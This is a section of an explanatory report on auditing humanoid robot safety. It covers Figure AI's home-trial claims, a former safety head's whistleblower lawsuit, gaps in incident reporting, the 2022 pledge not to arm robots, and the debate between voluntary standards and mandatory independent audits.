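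Figure's result comes from Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock. The 56% success rate in homes where the robot had not trained indicates something about its capability, but doesn't show how many of the 183 failed trials ended with the robot standing still and how many with something broken. No outsider has tested any of Figure's home demonstrations. In November 2026 Adcock hoped that a Figure robot could do hours of chores in any home within six months, but stressed that this was not a promise.

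In Koetsier's article on safety cages, Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that a company earns trust by showing how it finds failures, learns from them and changes the robot, since a polished demonstration contains none of the rare situations that matter. Koetsier also reports the view that if a robot has to fall back on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong earlier in its decisions. An auditor could test a company's safety claims by asking for the last twenty times its robots fell back on collision avoidance and what it changed after each.

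### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A company's own safety staff are best placed to collect such cases. Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at Figure, alleges that the company dismissed him for trying to do so. He sued in the federal court for Northern California on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). Investors had valued Figure at $39 billion two months earlier (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025).

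Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* gives the fullest account of the complaint. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for its robots when he arrived. Adcock and the chief engineer approved his safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. Gruendel says the company later showed investors a fairly complete safety plan and then cut it back, and that he warned this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

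In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard a robot could hit. He says the force was twenty times the threshold of pain and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a gash about six millimetres deep in the steel door. According to him, Figure largely abandoned a project to add an emergency stop for the robots in its workplace, and removed another safety feature because somebody disliked its appearance. Figure dismissed him in September, soon after his most serious warnings and about two months after giving him a raise of $10,000 a year.

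Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove his "falsehoods" in court. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that no trial had tested any of the claims as of early December 2026.

A verdict might not establish how safe the robots are, because the main dispute is whether Figure unlawfully punished an employee for raising concerns. Figure could win because it had other reasons to dismiss Gruendel, even if the impact test was accurate, or lose even if the robots never came close to injuring anyone. If the complaint describes the impact test correctly, the test shows how severe an injury could be, but risk also depends on how often the robot moves at that speed near a person. The test records and the repair history of the robot that hit the refrigerator would be more useful to an auditor than the verdict. They may become public during the case, or remain private if the two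 sides settle.

The allegations also show that an internal audit lacks authority if management controls the item in the last row of the table at the beginning of this section. Gruendel had the title, the access and the test results but, by his account, could not stop anything.

### What auditors can't learn without incident reports

The refrigerator incident became public only because somebody sued. US employers must report deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes to OSHA, but no one was hurt, so this rule would not have applied. Companies can keep such near misses private or never record them.

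Public databases can't fill the gap by themselves. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on the Figure case, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), includes an AI-generated summary of the allegations and explains why the monitor counts them as an incident or hazard. The entry helps researchers find the case but adds no robot logs or medical records. A database that depends on public accounts will also miss minor incidents, such as a dropped cup, that nobody writes about.

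Pooling reports matters because a dangerous error that each owner rarely sees can be frequent across a fleet. By the earlier estimate, a robot making ten handovers a day misreads a blanket and releases a cup over someone's lap once in 200 days. Each owner sees this about twice a year and may blame bad luck, but across 1,000 robots it happens five times a day. Only someone who receives all the reports can see that blankets are the common factor.

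Without such reports, an auditor can't calculate an accident rate, because that takes both the number of accidents and the hours of operation. Ten scalds would be alarming in 10,000 hours but might meet the maker's claim in ten million. The auditor also can't check whether the safety case left out a hazard, whether near misses became more common after an update, or whether a repair worked. Laboratory tests don't replace this information, because testers try only the situations they have thought of.

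Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, and it publishes much of the data. A similar rule for robots could cover injuries, falls near people, unintended releases of hot or sharp objects, and takeovers. Each report would need the software version, the command, the logs and the outcome, and each maker would have to report the total hours its robots ran. Near misses need a broader definition, and companies probably need some protection from punishment when they report them, since fear of fines would give them a reason not to detect near misses.

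The EU's planned duty to report serious incidents could start as late as August 2028. Humanoids may be working in many homes and factories before then, and designers could learn the most from their early accidents.

### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022, six robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) signed an open letter voluntarily promising not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software for them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to look for technical ways of reducing the risk. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

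The letter did not set up inspections, reporting requirements or penalties. There seems to be no public proof that a signatory has itself sold an armed robot. But in May 2024, Chinese soldiers in a joint exercise with Cambodia showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back, and news reports linked the machine to Unitree. Unitree has denied selling its robots to the military. The reports and the denial could both be true, because an army can buy through a dealer or attach a gun to a robot sold for research. Ghost Robotics, whose four-legged robots have carried rifles at trade shows, never signed the letter.

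To check compliance with the pledge, an auditor would need sales records, dealers' contracts and evidence of what the maker did when armed versions of its robots appeared. The signatories did not agree to provide any of these. The pledge therefore gives customers and journalists a standard to hold the companies to, but does little to control what happens after a sale. It also covers weapons mounted on robots more clearly than ordinary objects used as weapons, such as a kettle.

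### Voluntary standards or mandatory audits

Le Fil Robotique lists six recommendations, including a call by Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, for voluntary standards instead of binding regulation. The others include a national robotics strategy, less dependence on imported magnets and financial help for small manufacturers. Johnson would build on work under way at ISO, ASTM and NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute.

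There is a good case for keeping company reviews voluntary. The engineers who build walking robots know the most about how the robots fail, and a law that required today's solutions could block safer ones. Binding audits also need criteria, and the ISO standard for walking robots is still unfinished. An inspector with an unsuitable checklist could approve a dangerous robot and give its buyer false confidence. Agility's customers are warehouses and factories, which can demand evidence of safety and keep the robot behind a barrier until they get it.

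The last argument doesn't apply to homes, because a household can't inspect a balance controller and a visiting grandchild hasn't agreed to anything. Voluntary schemes also attract the companies that would have been careful anyway. If Gruendel's allegations are true, a company can show investors a safety plan and then drop it without anyone outside knowing. An independent record of Figure's tests would have helped the company disprove the allegations if they are false.

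An auditor can examine a maker's own safety case without an ISO limit for every danger, which weakens the objection that the standards are unfinished. The auditor would ask whether the safety claim is quantified, whether the tests match the limits of use, whether the maker repeated them after the last update and whether it counted the failures. A maker with no evidence that its robot stays upright beside a chair would fail this audit whatever the final standard requires.

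Few people understand both functional safety and neural networks, so a small company may wait months for a mandatory audit. Auditors may also become lenient if they depend on the maker for their next contract. A regulator could assign the auditor and collect the fee. It could also require a public summary that lists the scope, the software version and every unresolved objection but leaves out trade secrets. This would cost more than a voluntary scheme and slow some releases.

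Responsibility for safety oversight should probably be divided according to who will be near the robot. Industry can write the technical standards, since it will do most of that work anyway. Reporting serious incidents should be mandatory for everyone, because the value of the reports depends on complete data and a reporting rule doesn't dictate a design. For a robot that stays behind a barrier, the customer's own audit may be enough. Before a walking robot carries hot drinks to people in their homes, an independent body should review its safety case and have the power to refuse approval.
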